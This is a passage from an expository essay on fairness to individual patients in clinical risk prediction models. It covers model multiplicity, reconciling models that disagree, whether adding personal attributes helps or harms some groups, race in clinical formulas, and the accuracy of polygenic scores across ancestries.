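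On the personal theory, a probability expresses how willing a person would be to bet, given what they know. Two doctors can then assign Ruth different risks without either making a factual mistake. If the similarity metric is the difference in risk, it measures the difference between one doctor's opinions of two patients, and another doctor could reasonably reject it. The theory still implies that a doctor who has no information that distinguishes Ruth from the other patients, and who learns the long-run rate among them, should adopt that rate as the probability for her. A doctor who knows Ruth well will seldom be in that position.

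Karl Popper and others thought that a single case could have a real propensity, as a lump of arsenic has a propensity to kill anyone who eats it. This view fits individual fairness best, because under it there is a fact about each patient for the score to match. But Dawid finds little guidance on how to measure a propensity, except by using rates in groups.

A determinist may say that Ruth's risk was 0 or 1 all along. Treating patients according to their true risk would then require perfect foresight, and every score between 0 and 1 would be wrong. Dawid also considers a "deep" risk, the value at which the observed rate among similar patients would settle as doctors considered more and more facts about a patient. There is little evidence that the rate would settle, and the group of patients who share those facts would shrink to a single person before anyone could find out.

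Dawid denies that objective individual risks exist. He prefers to start with a forecaster's scores for individuals and test them on groups. The scores have to match the observed rates in every subset that anyone could select using the forecaster's information, which is a stricter test than multicalibration. He has proved that if two forecasters with the same information both pass, their scores must get closer and closer together as the number of cases grows without limit. This does not settle Ruth's score, because a forecaster could change the scores of any finite number of patients and still pass. Nor can any method guarantee scores that pass whatever the outcomes turn out to be. The scores also depend on the forecaster's information, so adding a blood test would change them.

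If Dawid is right, the high-risk patients at hospital B can still object that their hospital lacked the blood test. This objection does not require them to have a true risk, because their risk of 0.3 was the rate among people with a certain result on that test. A patient whose clinic used all the available information has a weaker case. She can say that another reasonable method would have given her a different score, but she cannot show that hers was wrong.

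### Equally good models, different scores

Several models can predict about equally well overall but give the same patient different scores, which is called model multiplicity. To measure how much one patient's score depends on the method, statisticians usually build a model many times, changing the training patients or some other choice each time, and record every score the patient receives.

Riley and Collins (2022) warned in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* that developers often use too few patients, and found that the resulting risk estimates were often considerably unstable. A developer normally sees only one sample and one model. But Riley, Pate and colleagues explain in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* that another sample of the same size from the same population could have produced a very different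 model, even with the same methods.

The largest study of the other choices concerns ovarian tumours. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) set aside 100 real patients from Leuven, Belgium, and trained 59,400 models to estimate each patient's risk of cancer. They combined 33 ways of building the model, six ways of defining measurements and handling missing data, and three hospitals as the source of the training patients. They trained models with each of the 594 combinations on 100 random samples, then repeated everything with larger samples drawn from synthetic data based on real patients.

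For each of the 100 patients, they calculated the range containing the middle 95% of the scores. They also counted how many models disagreed with the majority about whether the patient's risk reached the usual threshold of 10%. These are the averages:

| Training patients | Range of scores: only the sample varies | Range of scores: everything varies | Dissenting models: only the sample varies | Dissenting models: everything varies |
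|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1% | 11% |

More data nearly eliminated the differences due to sampling but barely reduced the rest. Even with 10,000 training patients, one woman's scores covered almost the whole scale from 0 to 1. The average AUROC, the usual summary of performance, stayed at 0.92 or 0.93, so it did not show how much an individual patient's scores varied.

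The 59,400 models varied in quality, however. With 10,000 training patients, the AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and some models had no clinical use. Part of the disagreement between models therefore comes from ones that a careful hospital would have rejected. But every model used the same six predictors, and varying those would probably have increased the disagreement.

Training the same neural network twice on the same data can give a patient different scores, because the network starts from random weights and processes patients in random order. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained each of several models 100 times and tested them on 10,000 simulated patients whose true risks they knew. With 500 training patients, a logistic regression was right about 73.4% of the time and a two-layer neural network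 about 73.0%. But for patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, the middle 95% of scores spanned a range of 0.26 for the regression and 0.49 for the network. With 5,000 training patients, these ranges shrank to 0.08 and 0.15.

When Miller and Blume kept the same 500 training patients and changed only the random starting point, the network's range was 0.14. The regression's range was zero because its fitting method is not random. In this test, changing the starting point had less than a third of the effect of changing the patients, although Miller and Blume describe the two effects as comparable.

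They also used records from a trial of heart attack treatments, in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. The neural network's scores again varied more than the regression's. Much of the variation was among high-risk patients whose scores stayed above the 7% threshold, so it often did not change the recommendation. The recommendation could change for a patient whose score moves between 0.06 and 0.08, but not for one whose score moves between 0.30 and 0.50.

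*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that greater model capacity reduces disagreement between predictions when it also improves accuracy. But the extra flexibility of Miller and Blume's networks made predictions vary more without making them more accurate than the regression's.

### Whether an arbitrary choice wrongs the patient

A hospital that picks one of several equally good models at random still treats identical records identically, so it can satisfy the Lipschitz condition for a suitable metric. But a patient could object that she missed a treatment because of a random starting point, which has nothing to do with her health. Miller and Blume call this "procedural arbitrariness".

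Barreñada and colleagues think that improving the health of patients as a whole is enough to justify basing decisions on a prediction model, even though an equally useful model would treat some patients differently. This is a good argument for using some model rather than none, particularly as doctors working without one also disagree with each other. However, it does not show that any choice among the models is acceptable.

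Unlike Marmor's judge, who had run out of reasons, a hospital can often reduce multiplicity. If it trained a model on 400 patients when it had records of 10,000, its patients could fairly complain about the avoidable variation, though they would have less reason to complain if only 400 records existed. It is also harder to excuse the variation on the grounds that expected benefit differs little close to a threshold, because two models might give the same woman risks as far apart as 0.05 and 0.40. If the second is closer to the rate among women like her, she loses a great deal by going untreated.

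When good models disagree about a person's risk, one remedy is to use the score that favours that person. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a tool for predicting reoffending and found that giving each inmate the lowest risk from a set of good models was an effective way to deal with the models' disagreements. This rule is harder to apply to a woman with an ovarian tumour, because she wants an accurate score rather than a low one. It would transfer more easily to a scarce treatment, for which every patient would want a high score, but raising everyone's score would not create more places.

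Hospitals could also average the models or train them to be more stable. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) measures instability by how far a model's predictions are from the median predictions of models trained on resampled data. But stability alone is a poor goal, because a model that gave every patient the average risk would be very stable.

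Some patients' scores are also less certain than others'. Two patients may both have a score of 12%, one based on a sample of 10,000 similar people and the other on a sample of 100. The 95% interval is about 11% to 13% for the first and 7% to 20% for the second. If the true rate in both patients' classes is 12% and the threshold is 15%, a new sample of 10,000 would almost never put the first patient over the threshold. A new sample of 100 would put the second patient over it about one time in five, and everyone else in that class would then get the wrong recommendation too.

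Whether this is unfair depends on why there are so few similar patients. Researchers cannot recruit thousands of people with a very rare disease. But if they recruited mostly from one ethnic group when others were available, patients from the other groups face a risk of error that better recruitment would have reduced.

A model could give no score when it has too little information. Barreñada and colleagues suggest, as a possible start, requiring each prediction to rest on the equivalent of at least ten patients. Ten is a very low minimum, since a 12% risk estimated from ten patients has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. A higher minimum would exclude more patients with unusual conditions, who would then have to rely on their doctor's judgement alone. Barreñada and colleagues also want doctors to discuss the uncertainty with patients and to treat the score as information, not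 an instruction.

### Using disagreement to find errors

Roth and colleagues argue that two equally accurate models cannot disagree about many patients unless at least one of them can be improved. Their procedure, Reconcile, needs two numbers: ε, the largest difference between scores that counts as agreement, and α, the share of patients on whom disagreement is tolerable. It then works as follows:

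1. Find the patients whose two scores differ by more than ε. Stop if they make up less than a share α of all patients.
2. Separate those to whom model A gives the higher score from those to whom model B does.
3. In each set, compare each model's average score with the share of patients who had the condition.
4. Choose the set and model for which the size of the set times the squared error is largest. Add the error to that model's scores in that set, and start again.

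For example, suppose A and B agree on 9,000 of 10,000 patients, but A scores the other 1,000 at 0.30 and B scores them at 0.10. These scores are 20 percentage points apart, so the observed rate among the 1,000 must be at least 10 points away from one of them. If 250 of the 1,000 have the condition, A is 5 points too high on average and B is 15 points too low. The procedure then raises B's scores for these patients to 0.25, only 0.05 below A's. This correction doesn't require any single patient's risk, because it uses the rate among all 1,000, which has a standard error of only 1.4 points.

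Each correction reduces the squared error of the model it changes, as in multicalibration, so the process must end. The corrected model may no longer be of the original type, such as a logistic regression. Roth and colleagues say this is how their method avoids the usual problem, which arises when developers search only within one type of model.

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tested the procedure 4,517 times on data about income, credit, crime and similar subjects. The theoretical limit averaged about 2,800 corrections, but every run finished within seven rounds. In nearly all cases no disagreements remained, and the models generally became more accurate. However, ε was 0.2 in these tests, so scores of 0.05 and 0.24 counted as agreement. At a 10% threshold, those two scores would give a woman with an ovarian tumour opposite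 recommendations.

A smaller ε requires more data, which must come from patients neither model has learned from. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of patients needed to guarantee the result for new patients grows with 1/(α³ε²), which is 800,000 when α is 0.05 and ε is 0.1. Roth and colleagues consider this requirement remarkably modest, partly because it doesn't depend on how complicated the models are. Few hospitals could meet it alone, although the quick results in practice suggest that less data may often be enough.

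The procedure makes models agree, but Roth and colleagues distinguish agreement from truth. If two models both gave 0.2 to everyone at hospital B, the procedure would change neither, even if that risk was wrong. The result can also depend on arbitrary choices, such as the order in which models are reconciled. When Behzad and colleagues reconciled several models one after another, the final squared error on one dataset was 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another.

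Both sides also have to agree on which data to test the models against. In the ovarian tumour study, some models disagreed because they were trained on patients from different hospitals, in Leuven, Rome or Malmö. Reconciling them on patients from Leuven would make them agree about patients there. But for a woman who has just moved to Leuven from Rome, someone would still face the reference class problem of deciding which hospital's patients she most resembles.

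Even a successful reconciliation can leave the models disagreeing about a share α of patients. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey who is in the last 1% and gains nothing from the models' agreement about everyone else. They suggest that a panel of experts could examine such cases, or that Kasey could get the more favourable score if he clearly prefers one outcome. Both are feasible because there are few such patients. But everyone with a disease that affects fewer than 1% of patients could be in this group, so the same people might depend on the panel every time.

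Roth and colleagues also describe a "contestable" model, which anyone can challenge by naming a set of patients whose scores look wrong. The developers test each challenge on a separate sample of data kept for this purpose, and correct the model if the set and its average error are both large enough. An association of patients with diabetes could win such a challenge, but Ruth could not bring one about her own predicted risk of 12%, because a set containing only her would be too small.

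## When personal information helps some patients and harms others

Many of the failures described so far came from missing information. Hospital B's high-risk patients went untreated for lack of a blood test, and Beth's clinic did not know about her inherited condition. More personalisation therefore seems like the natural remedy for unfairness to individuals.

Adding sex, age or ethnicity to a model can improve its average accuracy while making its predictions worse for some groups. This can happen because developers have data on a limited number of patients and fit formulas that are simpler than the disease. If they knew the exact rate of disease for every combination of recorded facts, an extra fact couldn't make predictions worse on average for any group. Adding sex, for example, would replace a blended rate with the correct rates for women and for men.

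### Two attributes in one formula

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, compared two logistic regressions that screen for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The personalised model used age group and sex, and the generic model did not. These were their error rates on the patients used to train them:

| Group | Patients | Generic model | Personalised model | Gain in points |
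|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | 11.3 |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | −2.8 |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | 1.2 |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | 0.2 |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | −2.6 |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | 2.8 |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | 1.0 |

The model performed worse for young men and older women when it used their age and sex. The losses were small, affecting about three of the older women and one or two of the young men. Suriyakumar and colleagues saw similar effects in test data, but numbers this small could easily be due to chance.

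Their constructed example shows that the problem can arise without bad luck. Suppose 25 young men and 25 old women have a disease, and 24 young women and 27 old men do not. A generic model, which uses neither age nor sex, does best by classifying everyone as healthy, which makes 50 errors. Suppose a personalised model adds *a* points for being young and *b* points for being female, and flags anyone with more than *c* points. Old men have no points, so *c* can't be negative if they are to remain unflagged. To flag the young men and the old women, *a* and *b* must each exceed *c*. Then *a* + *b* also exceeds *c*, so the model flags all the young women. Total errors fall from 50 to 24, but all 24 are healthy young women whom the generic model classified correctly.

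A developer can avoid this by giving each combination of age and sex its own term, or by training a separate model for each group. Both leave fewer patients to estimate each parameter from.

Choosing between models can also leave a group with no benefit from providing its data. In another of their examples, a personalised model can use only one of two diagnostic tests. One test leads to 25 errors overall and the other to 30, so the developer picks the first. Group A then has 20 errors, as many as under the generic model, although the rejected test would have cut them to 10.

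### What patients should get in return

Suriyakumar and colleagues propose a principle they call fair use: people who report personal characteristics should be able to expect better predictions in return. Let R_g(h) be the error rate of model h in group g, h₀ the generic model, and h_g the personalised model when it has the group's true attributes. No group should do better by withholding its information:

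R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀), for every group g

Nor should any group do better by passing itself off as another group g′:

R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_g′), for every pair of groups g and g′

Developers need to train only one extra model, the generic one, to check both conditions. Fair use doesn't compare one group's errors with another's, so a developer can't achieve it by making predictions worse for the group with fewer errors.

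The standard method is a logistic regression with a separate term for each attribute. In four of the six clinical datasets tested, it significantly violated fair use for at least one group's error rate. Using a separate model for each group removed every violation in one dataset but caused new ones in others. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that checking for violations is the most reliable way to avoid them.

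They examined one case in detail, a model that predicts death in intensive care among patients with acute kidney injury. The data covered 2,066 patients on continuous dialysis, 51.1% of whom died, and included 78 facts about each patient's health and treatment. Adding sex and race to the model had these effects in test data:

| Group | Error rate with sex and race | Gain over the generic model, in points | Gain from a model trained on that group alone |
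|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 55.5% | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| White women | 21.9% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Other women | 20.4% | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| Black men | 29.4% | −2.7 | 15.6 |
| White men | 21.9% | 8.1 | 3.7 |
| Other men | 25.3% | −1.9 | 1.3 |
| Everyone | 27.1% | 1.4 | |

Black men and men in the "other" category got worse predictions because the model used their race and sex. Men in the "other" category would have had an error rate 5.6 points lower if they had reported any other race. Suriyakumar and colleagues report both violations as statistically significant. But they tested the model on about 413 people, a fifth of the patients, with an average of 69 per group. In a group that size, a 2.7-point difference is about two patients, so the true size of the harm is very uncertain. The result also depends on the measure, since the personalised model ranked Black men by risk slightly better than the generic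 model did.

A larger weakness of fair use is that it only requires a personalised model to do as well as the generic one, which may itself be inaccurate. Black women gained 3.5 points from personalisation, so they had no reason to withhold their information. Yet the personalised model was still wrong about more than half of them, which is worse than tossing a coin. A model trained on Black women alone did far better, which suggests that the shared formula suited them badly.

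Suriyakumar and colleagues think a clinical model should use race only when there is evidence of a gain, but that hospitals should still record it to check how the model performs. They add that fair use "is not an individual-level guarantee", because a group can gain on average while some of its members lose.

### Race in clinical formulas

*What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) reports that at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity. A campaign against the practice began in 2019, led at first by medical students. By May 2026, medical societies had removed race from formulas for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies had refused to remove it from calculators for chest surgery risk and osteoporotic fracture risk, because they judged that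 the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved patients. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation and American pharmacy organisations called for medication decisions to use race-free estimates of kidney function, HMP Global Learning Network reported.

Lung testing is a case where better accuracy may not settle such a dispute. Doctors measure how much air a patient can blow out in one second and compare it with the amount expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Older formulas also used ethnicity and set a lower expected amount for Black patients. The formula that replaced them, published in 2022, uses one average for everyone, to which four ethnic groups contribute equally.

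Suppose the old formulas predict that a White man will blow out 3.5 litres and a Black man of the same age and height 3.0. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculate that the new formula moves the predicted value for Black adults 62% of the way towards the value for White adults, which here gives 3.31 litres. A Black man who blows out 2.6 litres reaches 87% of the old predicted value but only 79% of the new one. If his clinic investigates anyone below 80%, he will be investigated under the new formula but not under the old one. But if he is applying to be a firefighter, the same result could keep him from getting the job. In 1978, American regulators required a race adjustment in breathing tests for cotton workers to stop employers from turning away Black applicants.

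Whether the new formula is right about him depends on why Black Americans have lower average readings. If pollution, dangerous work and poverty explain the gap, the old formula treated damaged lungs as normal. The new formula in effect assumes that such causes explain 62% of the gap. Adibi and Sadatsafavi compare this with a recent estimate of 26.3% from their own earlier work. The new formula therefore still makes an assumption about race, even though the patient's race is not an input.

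It is hard to test directly which formula is more accurate, because nobody can observe how much air a sick person would have blown out if healthy. Researchers have instead checked which formula's results better predict illness and death. Adibi and Sadatsafavi show that this check can be misleading by testing a deliberately absurd formula, which predicts the same amount of air for everyone, whatever their age, sex or height. Its results had an AUROC of 0.787 for death within ten years, compared with 0.640 for the race-neutral formula and 0.604 for the race-specific one. One likely reason is that the absurd formula gives old people poor results, and old people die sooner.

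Patients and specialists also seem to disagree. In a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries, 40.0% preferred the race-specific lung formulas and 28.2% the race-neutral one. Among 66 American lung specialists in another survey, 9% recommended the race-specific formulas and 64% the race-neutral ones. Most respondents to the public survey (87.9%) were comfortable with a calculator that used race if their doctor explained why.

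The practical effects may be smaller than the argument suggests, at least for kidney care. Stanford FSI's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* describes a study of the race-free kidney formula introduced in 2021. The study found no evidence that switching to this formula had changed the care decisions measured. Its senior author, Sherri Rose, warned that changing the formula is not enough to address the social causes of kidney disease.

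### When no sample is large enough

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as harm, a hospital might not have enough patients to detect it. Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues, in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, studied a hospital that wants to know whether a personalised model improves accuracy in every group by at least some amount ε, or makes it worse in at least one. The hospital can make two mistakes: it can approve a model that harms a group, or reject a model that benefits them all. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that, whatever test the hospital uses, there are possible populations for which the average of these two error rates is at least

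1 − (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2) / √d

Here d is the number of groups and m is the number of patients in each.

Suppose a hospital with 50,000 records personalises its model with four yes-or-no attributes, such as sex, HIV status, smoking and being over 60. This gives 16 groups, with 3,125 patients in each if they are equal in size. For a gain of one percentage point, ε is 0.01, and the formula gives 1 − 1.87/4, or 53%.

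The difficulty comes from chance variation. Suppose the personalised and generic models disagree about 625 of the 3,125 patients in each group. If the true gain is one percentage point in accuracy, the personalised model should be right about 31 more patients than the generic one, but chance typically shifts that difference by about 25 patients in either direction. Even if all 16 groups truly gained a point, one or two of them would probably appear to have lost.

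Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that a hospital with 50,000 records can verify a one-point gain for every group only if it uses at most three yes-or-no attributes. With a record for each of the world's 8 billion people, the formula passes 50% at 19 attributes, which define 524,288 groups.

A bound above 50% can't be taken literally, since a hospital that tossed a coin would be wrong only half the time. In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) derived a tighter bound that never exceeds 50%. For the hospital with 16 groups it gives 46%, so even the best test might be little better than a coin toss. With three attributes it gives 42%, which suggests the earlier limit was optimistic. To bring the bound down to 25% with four attributes, the hospital would need at least 28,000 patients in each group, or about 450,000 in total.

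These results are for the worst case, and real populations may be easier to test. Predictions of a quantity can also be easier to test than yes-or-no predictions. An improvement of 33 points can be detected with fewer than half a million records, but the gains developers hope for from one more attribute are often small.

Cornelis and colleagues added age (over or under 45) and race (White or not) to a model that predicted whether intensive care patients would stay for more than three days. Accuracy rose by 0.26 percentage points overall among 13,337 test patients. It rose for White patients of both age groups, but fell by 0.26 points for older non-White patients and by 2.16 points for the 696 younger non-White patients. The researchers were looking for a gain of 0.2 points in every group, but the bound on the error was above 40%, so the data could not show reliably whether every group benefited.

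Cornelis and colleagues expect that a developer in this position would keep the generic model. This is a sensible default when the information is sensitive or costly to collect, because patients shouldn't have to disclose their HIV status for a benefit nobody can demonstrate. But the same uncertainty affects decisions to remove an attribute. A medical society that dropped ethnicity from a fracture calculator might be equally unable to show that no group would be worse off. When the data are inconclusive, the result depends on who has the burden of proof, which can't be settled statistically.

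### Genetic scores and distance from the training data

Some personal information varies by degrees, and sorting patients into groups then hides part of the problem. Polygenic scores are an example. They estimate a person's inherited tendency towards a disease or trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants:

score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

Each x is the number of copies of a variant the person has, and each b is a weight that researchers estimate from people whose genes and traits they already know.

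Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, estimated weights for 84 traits from 371,018 people in UK Biobank labelled as white British. They then applied the scores to 36,778 people in ATLAS, a biobank in Los Angeles. To measure how far each person was from the training population, they placed everyone's genes on 20 axes that capture the main patterns of variation in the training data, and took the straight-line distance to the centre. For each person they also estimated the score's accuracy:

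accuracy = 1 − (remaining uncertainty about the person's genetic tendency) / (variance of that tendency)

An accuracy of 1 means that the score captures the tendency perfectly, and 0 means that it carries no information.

Accuracy fell steadily with distance, with an average correlation of −0.95 across the 84 traits. It also fell within ancestry groups. Among people of European ancestry in Los Angeles, accuracy was 14% lower in the most distant tenth than in the closest tenth. For height, average accuracy was 0.71 in both the most distant tenth of Europeans and the closest tenth of Hispanic Latino people. About 6% of people in ATLAS did not fit into any ancestry group, and their accuracy for height ranged from 0.21 to 0.63. Reporting a single accuracy figure for each group would therefore mislead many people in the groups and leave out those who don't fit into one.

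The correlation of −0.95 is less impressive than it looks, because Ding and colleagues calculated accuracy from a statistical model that makes it depend almost entirely on distance from the training data. The model assumes that each variant has the same effect in everyone. They also compared the scores with measured heights, and the match worsened with distance (a correlation of −0.92). But they averaged the results over 20 bands of distance, which smooths out the differences between individuals.

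Later work has found those differences to be large. *Three Open Questions in Polygenic Score Portability* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which also uses UK Biobank data, reports that accuracy is extremely noisy from one person to the next and that genetic distance predicts it poorly. Socioeconomic measures explained the variation about as well as genetic distance did. How accuracy changed with genetic distance also depended on the trait and the measure of accuracy. For several immunity-related traits, accuracy dropped almost to zero at moderate distances. For type 2 diabetes, the share of flagged people who had the disease stayed roughly constant with distance, while sensitivity increased.

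These results are consistent with the average decline. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (2026) reports that scores developed in Europeans explained, on average, only 3.8% as much variation among people of African ancestry as among Europeans. "African ancestry" is a crude category, since *Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations* reports that accuracy can differ as much between African ancestries as between continental ancestries outside Africa. Distance therefore helps describe populations but only weakly predicts how wrong one person's score is.

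### What a patient's own reliability figure can settle

A clinic could still give each patient their score with an estimate of how reliable it is, which doesn't require knowing the patient's true risk. Unlike subgroup checks, the estimate would help a Hispanic patient whose score is as reliable as many Europeans' scores, a European patient whose score is less reliable than the group's average suggests, and people who belong to no recognised group.

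But the estimate is least dependable for the patients who most need it. In simulations by Ding and colleagues, intervals that should have contained a person's true genetic tendency 90% of the time did so 89.7% of the time for the tenth of people genetically closest to the training data, and 82.4% of the time for the most distant tenth. The method can be less reliable on real genetic data than in simulations. A variant that lowers the number of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, is common in people of African ancestry but rare in the white British training data, so the scores left it out. People genetically distant from the training population tended to have lower neutrophil counts but higher scores, and the method overestimated the accuracy of African Americans' scores because it could not account for the missing variant.

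A correct reliability figure would not make the resulting treatment fair either. For example, two groups of 10,000 people could have the same distribution of inherited tendencies towards heart disease, with scores that are calibrated in both groups but have an accuracy of 0.71 in one and 0.21 in the other. A hospital offers early screening to anyone whose score is at least 1.5 standard deviations of genetic tendency above average. About 670 people in each group have a true tendency that high. But less accurate scores stay closer to the average, so about 375 people in the first group reach the threshold and only about five in the second.

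Telling people in the second group that their scores are unreliable would stop their doctors from treating a low score as reassurance, but it would not get anyone screened. The hospital could use family history or blood tests to find more of the people at risk, and researchers could recruit more people like them, as Ding and colleagues recommend. How much the hospital or the researchers owe them depends on why the data are missing and how much it would cost to collect them, which can't be learned from a reliability figure.
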